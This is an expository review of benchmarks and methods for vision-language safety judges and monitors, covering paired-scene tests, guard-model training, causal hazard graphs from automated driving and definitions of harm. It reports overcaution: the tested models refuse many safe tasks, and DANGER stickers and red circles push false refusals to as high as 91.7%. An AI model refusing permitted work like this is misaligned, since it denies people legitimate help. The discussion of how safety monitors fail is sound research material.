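An instruction can turn a safe scene into a dangerous one. An earlier benchmark, MSSBench (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, *Multimodal Situational Safety*, 2024), tested this by keeping the request fixed and changing the picture. For example, a user asks how to practice running, and the picture shows either a clear walkway or the edge of a cliff. Half of the 1,960 examples are safe and half are unsafe. The eight models tested mostly helped in both cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of them, responded correctly in 94.8% of the safe conversations but only 43.5% of the unsafe ones. On household robot tasks, the figures were 98.4% and 13.4%.

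The two pictures for a conversation usually showed entirely different places, so a model could do well by being cautious about cliffs in general, without considering what the user wanted to do there.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardianBench*, remove this shortcut by keeping the picture fixed and changing the instruction. In one living room, a candle and a lighter are on a coffee table, and there are curtains by the window. Lighting the candle on the table is safe, but lighting it and putting it on the windowsill could start a fire. The benchmark has 1,512 pairs of this kind. Write i for the instruction and v for the scene. A hazard qualifies if

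*H_T(i) = 0, H_V(v) = 0 and H_C(i, v) = 1,*

which means that the instruction is harmless by itself, the scene is harmless by itself, and carrying out the instruction in that scene is dangerous.

To decide what counts as dangerous, Lu and colleagues had trained annotators score the severity and likelihood of harm from 1 to 5, and kept only hazards where the product of the two scores was at least 9. This avoids borderline cases, but it also excludes a disaster with severity 5 and likelihood 1, which a household robot should perhaps still avoid.

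They tested 16 VLMs. Their main averages leave out three Google models, because related models had helped to create the benchmark.

| Outcome for a pair, average of 13 models | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same verdict for both instructions | 70.0% |
| Different verdicts, both correct | 24.1% |
| Different verdicts, both wrong | 5.9% |

When the models gave both instructions in a pair the same verdict, it was usually "safe". On average, they approved 88.1% of the safe instructions but caught 30.1% of the unsafe ones. GPT-5.2 got both verdicts right in 15.7% of pairs, and the best of the 13 models, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, did so in 38.6%. Most of these models date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

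The instruction had some influence. When a model gave different verdicts, it was correct about four times in five. Many of the unchanged verdicts could therefore come from a threshold that is too permissive, as with SafetyPairs. But a permissive threshold can't explain why the models so often failed to mention what made the instruction dangerous. Lu and colleagues had a language model compare the written reasons for each wrong verdict with a reference answer. In 78% of missed hazards, the reasons left out the critical part of the scene, such as the curtains. Most wrong verdicts followed logically from the reasons given.

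The pictures were generated, so Lu and colleagues also wrote 50 pairs of instructions for real photographs. On average, the 16 models got both verdicts right in only 49.4% of these pairs, though this was much better than on the generated scenes.

Lu and colleagues combined reinforcement learning on whole answers with a loss that raises the log-probability of "unsafe" relative to that of "safe" for unsafe instructions and lowers it for safe ones. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of test pairs with both verdicts correct rose from 27.7% before training to 74.3% with reinforcement learning alone and 90.8% with the added loss. Fine-tuning the model on the correct labels gave 83.5%.

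The test pairs were produced the same way as the training pairs, which limits what we can conclude from the gain. Both instructions in a pair go with the same picture, so a VLM can't get the answer from the picture alone, but it might get it from the wording of the instruction. If the language model that wrote the instructions tended to mention windowsills or ovens in the dangerous versions, training could teach a VLM to associate those words with danger. When Lu and colleagues showed the instructions to three language models without the pictures, the models rated nearly all of them harmless. This suggests that the wording has few obvious clues, but a classifier trained on the pairs can pick up subtler patterns than a model that wasn't.

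### Crossing images with requests

A two-by-two design pairs each of two pictures with each of two requests, which guards against shortcuts based on the picture or the wording alone. The test set of JudiBench, a benchmark by He and colleagues, has 123 such quartets. Δ is nonzero in 60 of them and zero in another 60, and the remaining 3 have a label that annotators couldn't settle.

One quartet combines the two crops of the lifting sling mentioned earlier, only one of which shows the damage, with two requests, one about lifting a load and one about using the sling in a lesson without a load. Only lifting with the visible damage counts as a risk from the combination, so Δ = (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1. But lifting calls for a warning with either crop, so changing the crop changes the risk label without changing what the assistant should do.

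This is why JudiBench has four possible verdicts: allow, warn, review and refuse. "Review" means asking for a fact that would settle the matter. If a photograph shows a fire and the user asks where the elevator is, the assistant should warn against using it. If the user asks about a fire extinguisher with an illegible label, the assistant should ask what kind it is.

People find these judgments fairly hard. Two annotators working separately chose the same action for 85.5% of 27,819 cases. Of their disagreements, 36% were between "allow" and "warn", and only 2% were between the extremes of "allow" and "refuse". They agreed more often (89.9%) when checking whether a given change to a case should alter the judgment, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to list relevant and irrelevant changes.

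He and colleagues also trained a guard model, JudiAct, from Qwen3-VL-4B. It first writes three short notes: a fact from the input, a condition on giving help, and how the rules apply. It then uses these notes, together with the original input, to reach a verdict. Part of its training compares related cases directly. For a pair in which case 1 is risky and case 2 isn't, let s₁(1) be the log-probability the model gives to "risky" for case 1, and so on. The loss is

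*−log [e^A / (e^A + e^B)], where A = s₁(1) + s₂(0) and B = s₁(0) + s₂(1).*

A is the score for the correct assignment of the two labels and B is the score for the reverse. Making the model more inclined to say "risky" for both cases raises A and B equally and leaves the loss unchanged, so the model can reduce the loss only by distinguishing the two cases. For a quartet, the loss compares the correct assignment with every other arrangement of the same labels.

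This problem is still far from solved. JudiAct's labels gave the correct value of Δ in 72 of the 120 settled quartets, or 60%, compared with 2.5% for the larger Qwen3-VL-8B without this training. But a model that labeled every case "no risk" would score 50%, because it would get Δ right in all 60 quartets without an interaction. A stricter test requires all four labels to be right. In the 60 quartets with an interaction, JudiAct passed this test in 19 and Qwen3-VL-8B in none.

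JudiAct's probabilities contained more information than its labels. When He and colleagues calculated the interaction from the probabilities, it had the right sign in 78% of the quartets with an interaction. The special loss for related cases raised the F1 score for combined risk only from 49.2% to 50.5%.

### Rules as part of the input

The verdict depends on the rules as well as on the picture and the request. JudiBench tests this with some of its 291 context pairs, each of which changes one factor. Replacing a rule can change the correct action, but reordering or renumbering the same rules never should.

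When a new rule changed the correct action, JudiAct scored 70.2%, compared with 17.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B. This score averages how well the model recognized whether a rule called for intervention and how often it chose the right action both before and after the change. When the rules were only reordered or renumbered, JudiAct chose the right action in both versions 88.9% of the time. The samples are modest, since 172 of the 291 pairs concern the combination of image and request, leaving 119 for all other factors.

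Piao and colleagues labeled the same pictures under five policies and found that guard models trained on a single policy did badly on unfamiliar policies. Many such models have a fixed list of categories. A user of Llama Guard, for example, can switch off one of its 14 categories but would have to retrain the model to reorganize them. Piao and colleagues give their model the policy along with the picture during training and reward it for the verdict that is correct under that policy.

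*General Hazard Detection* (Ng, Lim and colleagues, 2026) defines a hazard as the violation of a written rule. Its dataset has 3,006 photographs of traffic, construction sites and warehouses, each with five sets of rules taken mainly from American workplace regulations and Australian road rules. The model must decide whether the scene complies with a set of rules, violates it or is outside its scope.

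Of the 15,030 combinations of photograph and rule set, 60% are labeled "not applicable". These labels work as conditional invariances. If a photograph contains no ladder, changing the rule about ladders should not change the verdict.

Ng and colleagues removed clauses containing words such as "except" or "unless" from the rules in their dataset to make the rules easier to interpret. Real safety rules often depend on such clauses. For example, "Keep children away from the stove unless an adult is holding their hand" allows a child near the stove if an adult is holding the child's hand. Without the exception, the same scene would be a violation. The dataset therefore tests whether a model can apply a given rule, but it mostly leaves out conditional rules.

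Sometimes the relevant norms are unwritten and depend on where people are. In MSSBench, 120 of the 1,960 examples concern offenses against cultural or religious beliefs. To judge such a case, a model must first recognize the cultural setting. *MiSCHiEF* (Banerjee, Madi and colleagues, 2026) tests that ability with 279 pairs of similar pictures from different cultures, such as a person wearing kente cloth and a person wearing a poncho. Another 190 pairs concern safety, such as a woman plugging a lamp into an outlet and a woman plugging in a fork.

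GPT-4o chose the right picture about 93% of the time for both cultural and safety pairs when given one caption and two pictures. When given two captions and two pictures, it matched them correctly for only 57% of the cultural pairs and 58% of the safety pairs. The test doesn't involve safety verdicts, and GPT-4o is an old model. But a monitor that misidentifies the setting could apply the wrong community's norms even with complete and accurate information about every community's norms.

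### How the number of conditions grows

Suppose a hazard requires k conditions and disappears if any one of them is missing. There are 2^k scenes and k × 2^(k−1) pairs of scenes that differ in one condition. The correct verdict differs within only k of those pairs. In the other k × (2^(k−1) − 1) pairs, a classifier must ignore the change, although the same change alters the verdict when all the other conditions are present.

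| Conditions for the hazard | Possible scenes | Single changes | Verdict should change | Verdict should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 32 | 80 | 5 | 75 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5,120 | 10 | 5,110 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 10,485,760 | 20 | 10,485,740 |

Newer benchmarks involve more factors. In *MCBench* (2026), the verdict depends on a picture, a sound recording and something a person says. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) uses multi-turn conversations about a picture, in safe and unsafe versions that differ only in the user's intent. Any test set can cover only a tiny fraction of the combinations, and a single quartet varies two factors and holds the others fixed.

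A designer can shorten the list by grouping its entries. For a single hazard, every entry follows from statements such as "ignore the child if the burner is off". A hazard with k conditions has only k × (k − 1) of these statements, which is 6 for the pan and 380 for a hazard with 20 conditions. But a second hazard can make such a statement false. For example, "ignore the burner if no child is within reach" is correct for the pan but wrong if a towel is touching the burner. The designer therefore has to recheck every statement each time they add a hazard.

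With an equation, the designer only has to add the new hazard. The kitchen is unsafe if either *burner lit × handle projecting × child within reach* or *burner lit × towel touching burner* equals 1. Anyone can then check whether a change matters by calculating the verdict before and after it.

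## Writing down the causal structure of a hazard

The kitchen's equation was easy to write because the kitchen is imaginary. For a real hazard, someone has to choose the variables, decide which ones influence which, define the outcome and check the result against data. Engineers who work on automated driving have made a lot of progress on this, and a designer of safety classifiers can expect the same difficulties.

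### A causal graph for slippery roads

Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving*, drew a causal graph of how poor grip between tires and road endangers an automated car. They count grip as reduced when the coefficient of friction, μ, is 0.4 or less. On a level road, tires can slow a car at a rate of at most about 9.8 × μ m/s², which is 3.9 m/s² at this threshold, roughly half of what a dry road allows.

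The graph ends in a measure of criticality, roughly the combined risk to everyone involved if the traffic situation continues. The measure combines two ratios. The Brake Threat Number is the deceleration that the driving task requires divided by the deceleration available, and the Steer Threat Number is the same ratio for sideways acceleration. If either is above 1, the car can't do what the task requires. For example, a car that has to brake at 3 m/s² to take a bend has a Brake Threat Number of about 0.4 on a dry road with μ = 0.8, about 0.8 when μ = 0.4, and about 3 on ice with μ = 0.1.

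Koopmann and colleagues list 39 variables. Some describe the surroundings, such as air temperature, dew point, the share of the road under ice, and leaves or oil on the surface. Others describe the car, such as its mass, speed, tire type, tire pressure and planned steering. In one causal chain, rain and freezing temperatures produce ice, ice lowers friction, and low friction makes the car unstable. An arrow in the graph means only that one variable may directly influence another, so the substantive assumptions are in the missing arrows, which rule out direct influence.

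Koopmann and colleagues state the context in which their graph of a slippery road applies, because a graph of everything that could matter would never end. The road has a curve or a junction and no temporary changes such as roadworks. There are no other vehicles relevant to what the automated car does. Roadside structures, weather and digital information can vary freely. Adding assumptions simplifies the graph but reduces the number of situations it covers.

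They want the graph to answer four questions:

1. Do the variables that lead to low friction explain when it occurs?
2. How much does low friction increase criticality?
3. How much of the measured criticality does low friction explain?
4. How much would a given safety rule reduce criticality?

For the second question, they compare two interventions. Writing φ for criticality and "do" for setting a variable, the average causal effect is

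*ACE = E(φ | do(low friction)) − E(φ | do(normal friction)),*

where E is the average. For the third, they calculate 1 − E(φ | do(normal friction)) / E(φ), the share of average criticality that would disappear if friction were always normal. The fourth question applies to rules such as "do not drive when it is raining at least 10 mm an hour and the temperature is 0 °C or below". A rule to stay five meters from other road users would also lower the average, but it wouldn't help a car that swerves on an empty icy road.

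### Measuring the effect without making ice

An experiment would measure the effect of low friction directly, but as Koopmann and colleagues note, nobody could justify putting black ice on a public road. Ordinary driving data can replace the experiment if the car records the right variables. For example, speed is a confounder if it affects both how well the tires grip and how hard the car has to brake. Comparing only drives at the same speed removes this confounding.

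The general formula is

*P(φ | do(friction)) = Σ P(φ | friction, s) × P(s),*

where the sum runs over every combination s of the adjustment variables. An analyst compares slippery and normal drives within each combination, then weights the results by how common each combination is.

A program computed from the graph that adjusting for nine variables is enough: speed, planned acceleration, planned steering, wheel slip, slip angle, and the type, temperature, pressure and wet-grip rating of the tires. The car's sensors and computers can supply most of these, and the tire markings can supply the rest. Weather and the state of the road are left out because, according to the graph, they influence criticality only through friction or one of the nine. Leaving them out saves a good deal of measurement. But even with three levels per variable, there would be 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations, and the analyst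 would need both slippery and normal drives in each one that matters.

An adjustment set of this kind can't include anything that friction influences, so using these nine variables assumes that the graph has no path from friction to speed or wheel slip. This assumption is false over several seconds, because wheels slip more on ice and a sensible car slows down. It is more reasonable for a single moment, and Koopmann and colleagues say that their structure suits short time scales. Wheel slip and slip angle are also missing from their list of 39 variables, which suggests that a graph of this size is hard to keep consistent.

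### What the graph leaves open

Koopmann and colleagues' graph leaves out much of what makes traffic dangerous. It excludes other relevant vehicles because including them tends to create cycles. If one car brakes, the car behind it brakes too, and the first driver may react to that. Each car's speed then influences the other's, but the mathematics behind the graph doesn't allow arrows to form a loop. The kitchen example would have the same problem if it included an adult, because the child's approach would make the adult step forward, which would make the child back away. Giving each variable a separate copy for every moment would remove the loop, and Koopmann and colleagues propose this for future work.

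The outcome is also incomplete. In an early example, they take the larger of the two threat numbers, but in the main graph they leave the combination undefined because choosing it would require calibration experiments. The choice can change which situation counts as more critical. Suppose one situation has a braking number of 0.9 and a steering number of 0.2, while both numbers are 0.6 in another. The first is more critical if we take the larger number, but the second is more critical if we add them. Koopmann, Putze and colleagues (2025) published a revised version under the same title that uses the Brake Threat Number alone. That makes the outcome definite, but it no longer measures the danger in steering.

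Even an ordinary variable like "heavy rain" needs a chosen threshold. The American Meteorological Society counts rain as heavy above 7.6 mm an hour, while Germany's weather service requires more than 10 mm, so an hour with 9 mm is heavy only under the first definition. If the threshold is very low, the measured effect of heavy rain may disappear because the category includes drizzle.

They didn't fill the friction graph with data, and they left developing statistical tests for such graphs to later research. The graph is a carefully documented hypothesis, but this work doesn't show whether it is right.

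### A wrong graph with the right amount of rain

Koopmann and colleagues use a made-up example about heavy rain and braking distance to show that checking a graph is harder than it looks. They treat one causal model as reality and compare it with a second model from an imaginary expert. The other variables are the season, the car's speed and the climate region, and rain has different direct causes in the two models. Heavy rain raises the probability of a long braking distance from 40% to 60%, which is an average causal effect of 0.2 and a ratio of 1.5 between the two interventions.

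They then measure how far the expert's model is from reality in three ways, where zero means no difference.

| What they compare | Difference |
|---|---|
| How often heavy rain occurs | 0 |
| How heavy rain depends statistically on other variables | 0.0141 |
| How strongly the variables influence others | 0.0181 |

The wrong graph reproduces the frequency of heavy rain exactly. Anyone who checked only that would accept it.

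The second comparison detects this error, but it can't detect every error. Suppose homes with warning stickers have fewer projecting pan handles. The stickers may remind people to turn the handles in, or careful people may both turn in their handles and buy stickers. Both explanations can fit the same photographs perfectly, but handing out stickers would prevent burns only if the first is true.

The third comparison is about causes, so it is closer to what a designer wants to know. But it requires the true model, which is available only in invented examples. Estimating the strength of an influence from real data requires first assuming some of the graph's arrows, and those may be the ones in question. Koopmann and colleagues offer all three numbers as guidance for experts and set no cutoff for accepting a graph.

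### Triggering conditions in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, a car industry standard, already requires a list of dangerous conditions, though not a causal graph. It covers dangers that arise when nothing in the car is broken. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) traces these dangers to incomplete requirements and technical limitations, which the standard calls functional insufficiencies. A triggering condition is a specific condition, such as glare, fog or gravel, that activates one of these insufficiencies.

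*Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions* (Neurohr, 2023) sets out the standard's chain of events. A triggering condition on the road activates a weakness the car has had since the design stage, and the car then behaves dangerously. In some situations this leads to a hazardous event, which causes harm if nobody can control it.

A triggering condition depends on the system as well as the scene. Low sun doesn't bring a pedestrian closer to a car, but it can make a camera miss the pedestrian. In the kitchen, lighting belongs on both the list of changes to ignore, because it doesn't alter the correct verdict, and the list of triggering conditions, because it may alter the classifier's verdict. The standard is therefore more useful for deciding where to test invariance than for deciding what makes a scene dangerous.

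Engineers find triggering conditions largely by expert analysis. The standard recommends methods that include studying the requirements, the operating conditions and experience from the field. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies some of these methods to software that plans a car's path. According to *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025), engineers then turn the conditions into concrete test scenarios with pass/fail criteria. They also need to sort the lists that an analysis produces. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) describes a hazard analysis in which only 55 of the 103 causal scenarios could involve triggering conditions. Many of the others were faults in control units or communication networks, which a different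 standard covers.

Neurohr also estimated the effects of the listed conditions, using 900 combinations of settings in CARLA, a driving simulator. In the simulated scenario, an automated car crosses a junction while a cyclist turns in front of it without yielding, and the outcome is how hard the car has to brake. Parked cars that block the view increased the required braking by 2.01 m/s², from about 2.5 to 4.5. Low light increased it by 0.85 m/s² compared with bright light. Heavy rain changed it by only −0.03 m/s², because the simulator didn't implement the effect of rain. A designer who took this result at face value would delete the arrow from rain to danger in the causal diagram.

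### Seeing a condition and setting it

In *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025) recommend that experts draw the graph and that data supply the probabilities, since people are poor at estimating probabilities and data alone are a weak basis for drawing arrows. In one of their examples, which uses invented numbers, a camera misses some objects, and weather affects both the light and the camera's performance. The table, calculated from their probabilities, shows how often the camera misses an object when the light happens to be at a given level, compared with when someone sets it to that level.

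| Light on the object | Misses when the light happens to be at this level | Misses when someone sets it to this level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.2% | 5.8% |
| Medium | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| High | 4.8% | 5.9% |

High brightness goes with good performance because it usually means sunshine. In any given weather, though, performance is slightly worse at high brightness than at medium. An engineer who relied on the first column would brighten the pictures before the camera's software processed them, which would raise misses from 5.5% to 5.66%. Shifting them toward medium brightness would instead lower misses to 5.39%.

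In a larger example, also with invented numbers, a car has two sensors and usually misses an object only if both fail. Dense traffic hides objects from the first sensor and directly impairs the second. About 82% of the traffic's effect on missed objects comes through the second sensor alone and 2% through the first alone. The remaining 15% or so appears only when both paths operate together, like the interaction between the burner and the child, so it can't be found by measuring each path separately.

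A graph can't include a cause that nobody considers. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) examined three possible causes of missed objects in detail, including traffic density, because these occurred relatively often and had labeled data. A rare cause that nobody has labeled would meet neither criterion. In *Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems*, Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) openly assume that the relevant danger factors are limited in number and leave traces in a growing body of data. They offer some evidence from passenger cars in German cities, but call it inconclusive. The assumption is more doubtful for a classifier that must judge any photograph a user uploads.

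### Why photographs don't reveal the variables

Causal representation learning, a research program that Schölkopf and colleagues set out in 2021, might avoid this work by training a network to discover the variables in photographs. The main obstacle was already known from a 2019 result by Locatello and colleagues. As *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) summarizes it, nobody can identify the hidden variables without extra supervision or enough statistical variety in the data.

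A small example shows why. Suppose two hidden variables determine every photograph: the burner's heat, b, and the child's distance from the stove, c. Both are measured from their averages, vary independently and follow the standard bell curve. Now define

*u = (b + c)/√2 and v = (b − c)/√2.*

The variables u and v also vary independently and follow the standard bell curve. Since b = (u + v)/√2 and c = (u − v)/√2, any process that turns b and c into a photograph can also start from u and v. Both descriptions produce the same photographs equally often, so no number of photographs can show which is correct. But changing u alone alters both the heat and the child's distance, so a requirement to ignore u, or respond to it, would be useless to a designer.

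Interventions can resolve this ambiguity. Suppose the burner is at the same heat in every photograph of a second batch, while the child's distance still varies. A feature that depends only on heat will stay constant across the batch, but one that mixes heat and distance will vary. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) proves that data from perfect interventions, which fix a variable completely, identify the hidden variables except for their order and scale. The result needs no assumptions about how the variables depend on one another. With imperfect interventions, each recovered variable may still be mixed with a few others.

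*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) proves a related result for two variables with one perfect intervention on each, even if nobody records which variable each intervention changed. It also proves that the variables' order and units remain ambiguous without more direct supervision. So a person might still have to work out that the network's "variable 7" represents the burner.

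These theorems are an advance on the negative result of 2019, but they don't help much with a collection of kitchen photographs. *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (2023) points out that it is unclear how to intervene on unknown variables. An image editor can turn off the burner in a picture, but only after someone has named the burner as a variable. Recovering the variables may not be enough either. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) constructs a two-variable case that meets the conditions for identification, but the identified model misrepresents what the actual interventions do.

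Supervision is the practical solution. People can label whether the burner is lit and where the handle points, as in the scene graphs described earlier, and a network can learn to predict those variables from pixels. The network can then label new scenes automatically, but people still have to choose which variables it predicts.

### What counts as harm

The outcome at the end of the graph needs a definition too. A scald is clearly harmful, but a judgment about a proposed action also depends on whether the action would be responsible for the harm, and researchers have defined responsibility in different ways.

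Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, build on the most widely accepted account of harm, which compares how well off a person is with how well off they would have been if the agent had not acted. They prefer to compare with a specified default action, which need not be inaction. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, ask whether the action actually caused the bad outcome. They say that, apart from its use of a default level of well-being, their definition differs from the comparative account only when the outcome would have been equally bad without the action.

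Suppose a household robot pushes a pan handle over the edge of the stove, and a child pulls the pan down. A second robot would have pushed the handle out if the first had not. Let the child's well-being be 1 if the child is unhurt and 0 if scalded, and let the first robot's default action be to leave the handle alone.

| Situation | Child's well-being |
|---|---|
| The first robot pushes the handle, as it did | 0 |
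| The first robot leaves the handle alone, and the second pushes it | 0 |
| The first robot leaves the handle alone, and the second stays idle, as it did | 1 |

Under the comparative account, we compare the first two rows. The child is equally badly off in both, so the first robot did no harm on this account. Beckers and colleagues allow some actual facts to be held fixed when testing for causes. They can hold fixed the fact that the second robot never touched the handle, and so compare the first row with the third. The push then counts as a cause of the scald, and since the child is worse off than the default level of 1, it also counts as harm.

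The disagreement affects which of the designer's two lists an edit belongs on. Under the comparative account, removing the second robot from the scene changes the verdict on the first robot's push from harmless to harmful, so the edit is safety-relevant. Under the other definition, the push is harmful either way, and the edit is safety-irrelevant. This definition seems better for a monitor that has to approve actions, because it would be absurd to let each robot push the handle on the grounds that the other would do it anyway.

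Whether a robot does harm also depends on the choice of default. A robot that watches a child reach for the pan and does nothing causes no harm if the default is to do nothing, but it does if the default is to turn the handle in. A monitor can avoid some of these disputes by setting responsibility aside and judging only the state an action leads to, such as a projecting handle over a lit burner with a child nearby.

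### Hazards that only a sign reveals

The kitchen's dangers are all visible, but many real dangers are not. One example is a closed metal cabinet with a high-voltage sign on the door. Removing the sign does not change the voltage, so it is a safety-irrelevant change. A counterfactually invariant classifier therefore has to ignore the sign, even though the sign may be the only visible evidence of danger.

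Suppose 30% of scenes with a sign and 1% of scenes without one are dangerous, and nothing else in the pictures helps predict danger. If 100 out of 1,000 scenes have signs, then 30 of those and 9 of the other 900 are dangerous. A classifier that ignores the sign can't tell any of the scenes apart, so it has to flag all of them or none.

| | Flags scenes with signs | Flags nothing | Flags everything |
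|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers caught | 30 | 0 | 39 |
| Dangers missed | 9 | 39 | 0 |
| False alarms | 70 | 0 | 961 |
| Total cost if a miss is as bad as 10 false alarms | 160 | 390 | 961 |
| Total cost if a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms | 520 | 1,950 | 961 |

If a miss is as bad as 10 false alarms, the best classifier that ignores signs flags nothing, and invariance adds harm equal to 230 false alarms. If a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the best such classifier flags everything, and invariance adds harm equal to 441 false alarms. The added harm is highest, at about 669 false alarms, when a miss is as bad as 25. Reading the sign helps whenever a miss is between about 2.3 and 99 times as bad as a false alarm, which probably covers most uses of a safety monitor.

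Accuracy does not reveal this drawback. A classifier that flags nothing is correct in 961 of the 1,000 scenes, while one that flags scenes with signs is correct in only 921, because most scenes with signs are safe. A designer who compared the two by accuracy would conclude that ignoring the sign was an improvement.

The high-voltage sign and the sticker in the fire-safety center's photographs are both connected with danger without causing it, but for different reasons. Electricians put up the sign because of the voltage, so that connection should hold wherever electricians follow the same rules. The sticker was connected with danger only because of where the photographs came from. Counterfactual invariance treats the two alike if the label comes from a voltmeter. If the label comes from annotators who see only the picture, the sign can influence it directly, so the choice between the two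 labeling graphs matters here. Invariant risk minimization would allow a classifier to use the sign as long as it meant the same 30% risk at every site.

A monitor that only watches should use the high-voltage sign as evidence, just as bright light is evidence of good weather in the camera example from Gansch and colleagues.

One remedy is to make invariance depend on what is visible. If the cabinet is open and shows bare live conductors, the verdict should be "unsafe" with or without a sign. If the door is closed, the sign may change the verdict. This requires defining the correct verdict by the risk a careful observer would infer from the picture, not by the actual voltage. The two definitions conflict when an editor erases the sign from a photograph of a closed, live cabinet. The cabinet is still live, but a careful observer would now estimate the risk at 1%, so whoever builds the test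 has to decide beforehand whether "safe" is a wrong answer.

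## What tests of current models show

Anyone who tests a safety judge has to decide beforehand which edits to a scene should change the verdict. Four studies published between March and October 2026 did this in different ways. Together they test both whether models ignore irrelevant changes and whether they respond to the hazard. Most of the models tested are small or mid-sized, and none is among the strongest of late 2026, so the best current models may well do better.

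### Colored circles on unchanged scenes

Hinojosa and colleagues drew colored circles on pictures and measured how often vision-language models refused a household task. They used 67 pairs of scenes from MSSBench, where the same instruction is safe in one picture and dangerous in the other, and 60 similar pairs of their own. The circles marked the relevant objects without changing the danger or the task. GPT-5 classified an answer as a refusal if the model declined or warned of any risk, and a separate score recorded whether the model named the true hazard.

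The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, on the MSSBench scenes. The last column is the refusal rate for unsafe tasks minus the rate for safe ones.

| Circle | Refused unsafe tasks | Named the true hazard | Refused safe tasks | Difference in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 10.4% | 14.9% | 19.4 points |
| White | 41.8% | 19.4% | 14.9% | 26.9 points |
| Green | 49.3% | 14.9% | 29.9% | 19.4 points |
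| Orange | 47.8% | 28.4% | 34.3% | 13.5 points |
| Yellow | 53.7% | 25.4% | 34.3% | 19.4 points |
| Red | 73.1% | 28.4% | 38.8% | 34.3 points |

Changing the circles from white to red raised refusals of unsafe tasks by 31 percentage points and refusals of safe tasks by 24. Red circles therefore mostly made the model more likely to refuse any task, and only slightly improved its ability to tell unsafe scenes from safe ones. With red circles, the model refused 49 of the 67 unsafe tasks but named the true hazard in only 19. With white circles, it refused 28 and named the true hazard in 13. Most of the additional refusals therefore failed to identify the true hazard. In one scene, the model noticed a knife inside a microwave when the circle was red, but took a white circle for a harmless annotation and went ahead with the task.

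The prompt, which told the model to focus on red circles, also contributed. When the prompt mentioned circles without naming a color, the model shown red circles refused only 46.3% of unsafe tasks and 17.9% of safe ones. The increase in false refusals is also uncertain. In another comparison on the same scenes, the model given circles and a focusing prompt refused 74.6% of unsafe tasks but only 16.4% of safe ones.

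The color affected other models less. For the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, red circles raised refusals of unsafe tasks from 44.8% to 55.2% and of safe tasks from 21.9% to 40.9%. LLaVA-HF-13B refused over 90% of both kinds of task with either color, so its refusal rates could hardly rise. On the 60 newer scenes, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 80.0% of unsafe tasks with white circles and 85.0% with red ones.

### Whether a circle is a hint

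A circle doesn't make a scene more dangerous, so a counterfactually invariant classifier would give the same judgment with or without it. But a circle around a knife helps viewers find the knife, and a viewer who had overlooked the knife would be right to change their judgment.

Comparing red circles with white ones removes only part of this difficulty. Both colors mark the same place, but people often use red to mark danger, so a viewer could take a red circle as a warning from someone who knew more about the scene. As with the high-voltage sign on a closed cabinet, whether the verdict may change with the color depends on whether it is about the actual danger or about what a careful observer would infer.

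Safe scenes help separate good uses of the circle from bad ones, because if a circle only directs attention, a model should still judge a harmless object to be harmless. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash roughly did so when Hinojosa and colleagues added circles without changing the prompt. GPT-5 named the true hazard in 65.7% of unsafe MSSBench scenes, up from 44.8%, while its false refusals rose only from 10.4% to 13.4%. Gemini's hazard naming rose from 47.8% to 71.6%, and its false refusals fell. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse when a prompt also told it to focus on the circles. Its refusals of unsafe tasks rose from 26.9% to 61.2% and its false refusals from 20.9% to 49.3%, but it named the true hazard barely more often.

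A word can have a larger effect than a color. On the newer scenes, a sticker reading "DANGER" raised false refusals from 20.0% to 73.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 23.3% to 91.7% for Qwen3-VL-32B. This test is similar to the example of the sticker on the kitchen wall. Such a sticker is a poor reason to refuse nine out of ten harmless tasks, though a cautious person might heed it in a room they couldn't see properly.

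Some of the color effect may be unrelated to danger, because a model might find a red circle more easily than a white one, especially against a white microwave. In *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025) asked nine VLMs questions such as which of two marked points is closer to the camera. Llama 4 Scout beat Gemini 2.5 Flash with red markers but lost to it with blue ones. Changing a marker's size or the position of its label usually had a larger effect than changing its color. Asking the models to name the circled object in each color would test whether they find the red circle more easily.

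### Both requirements at a chosen threshold

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both requirements on the same judges, which are language models that grade text. The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. If the evidence supports "the drug may reduce pain in adults", changing "adults" to "everyone" widens the claim's scope, and deleting "may" increases its strength. Either edit should change the verdict, but rewriting the sentence in a more formal style should not.

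One model wrote the edits and another checked them. Three annotators, who didn't know which sentence was the original, then decided whether each sentence claimed more than the evidence supported. Their majority answers left 246 edits that should change the verdict and 96 that should not. The researchers dropped two kinds of supposedly harmless edit, padding and added explanation, because the annotators couldn't agree that these left the claim unchanged.

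Chen, Chen and colleagues asked each judge for a graded score and set the cutoff so that the judge kept its verdict after at least 90% of the harmless edits. Comparing judges at their usual thresholds would be misleading, because a judge that changes its verdict after almost any edit would look very sensitive.

| Judge | Kept its verdict after a harmless edit | Changed its verdict after a meaningful edit |
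|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 56.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 90.6% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.8% | 40.8% |
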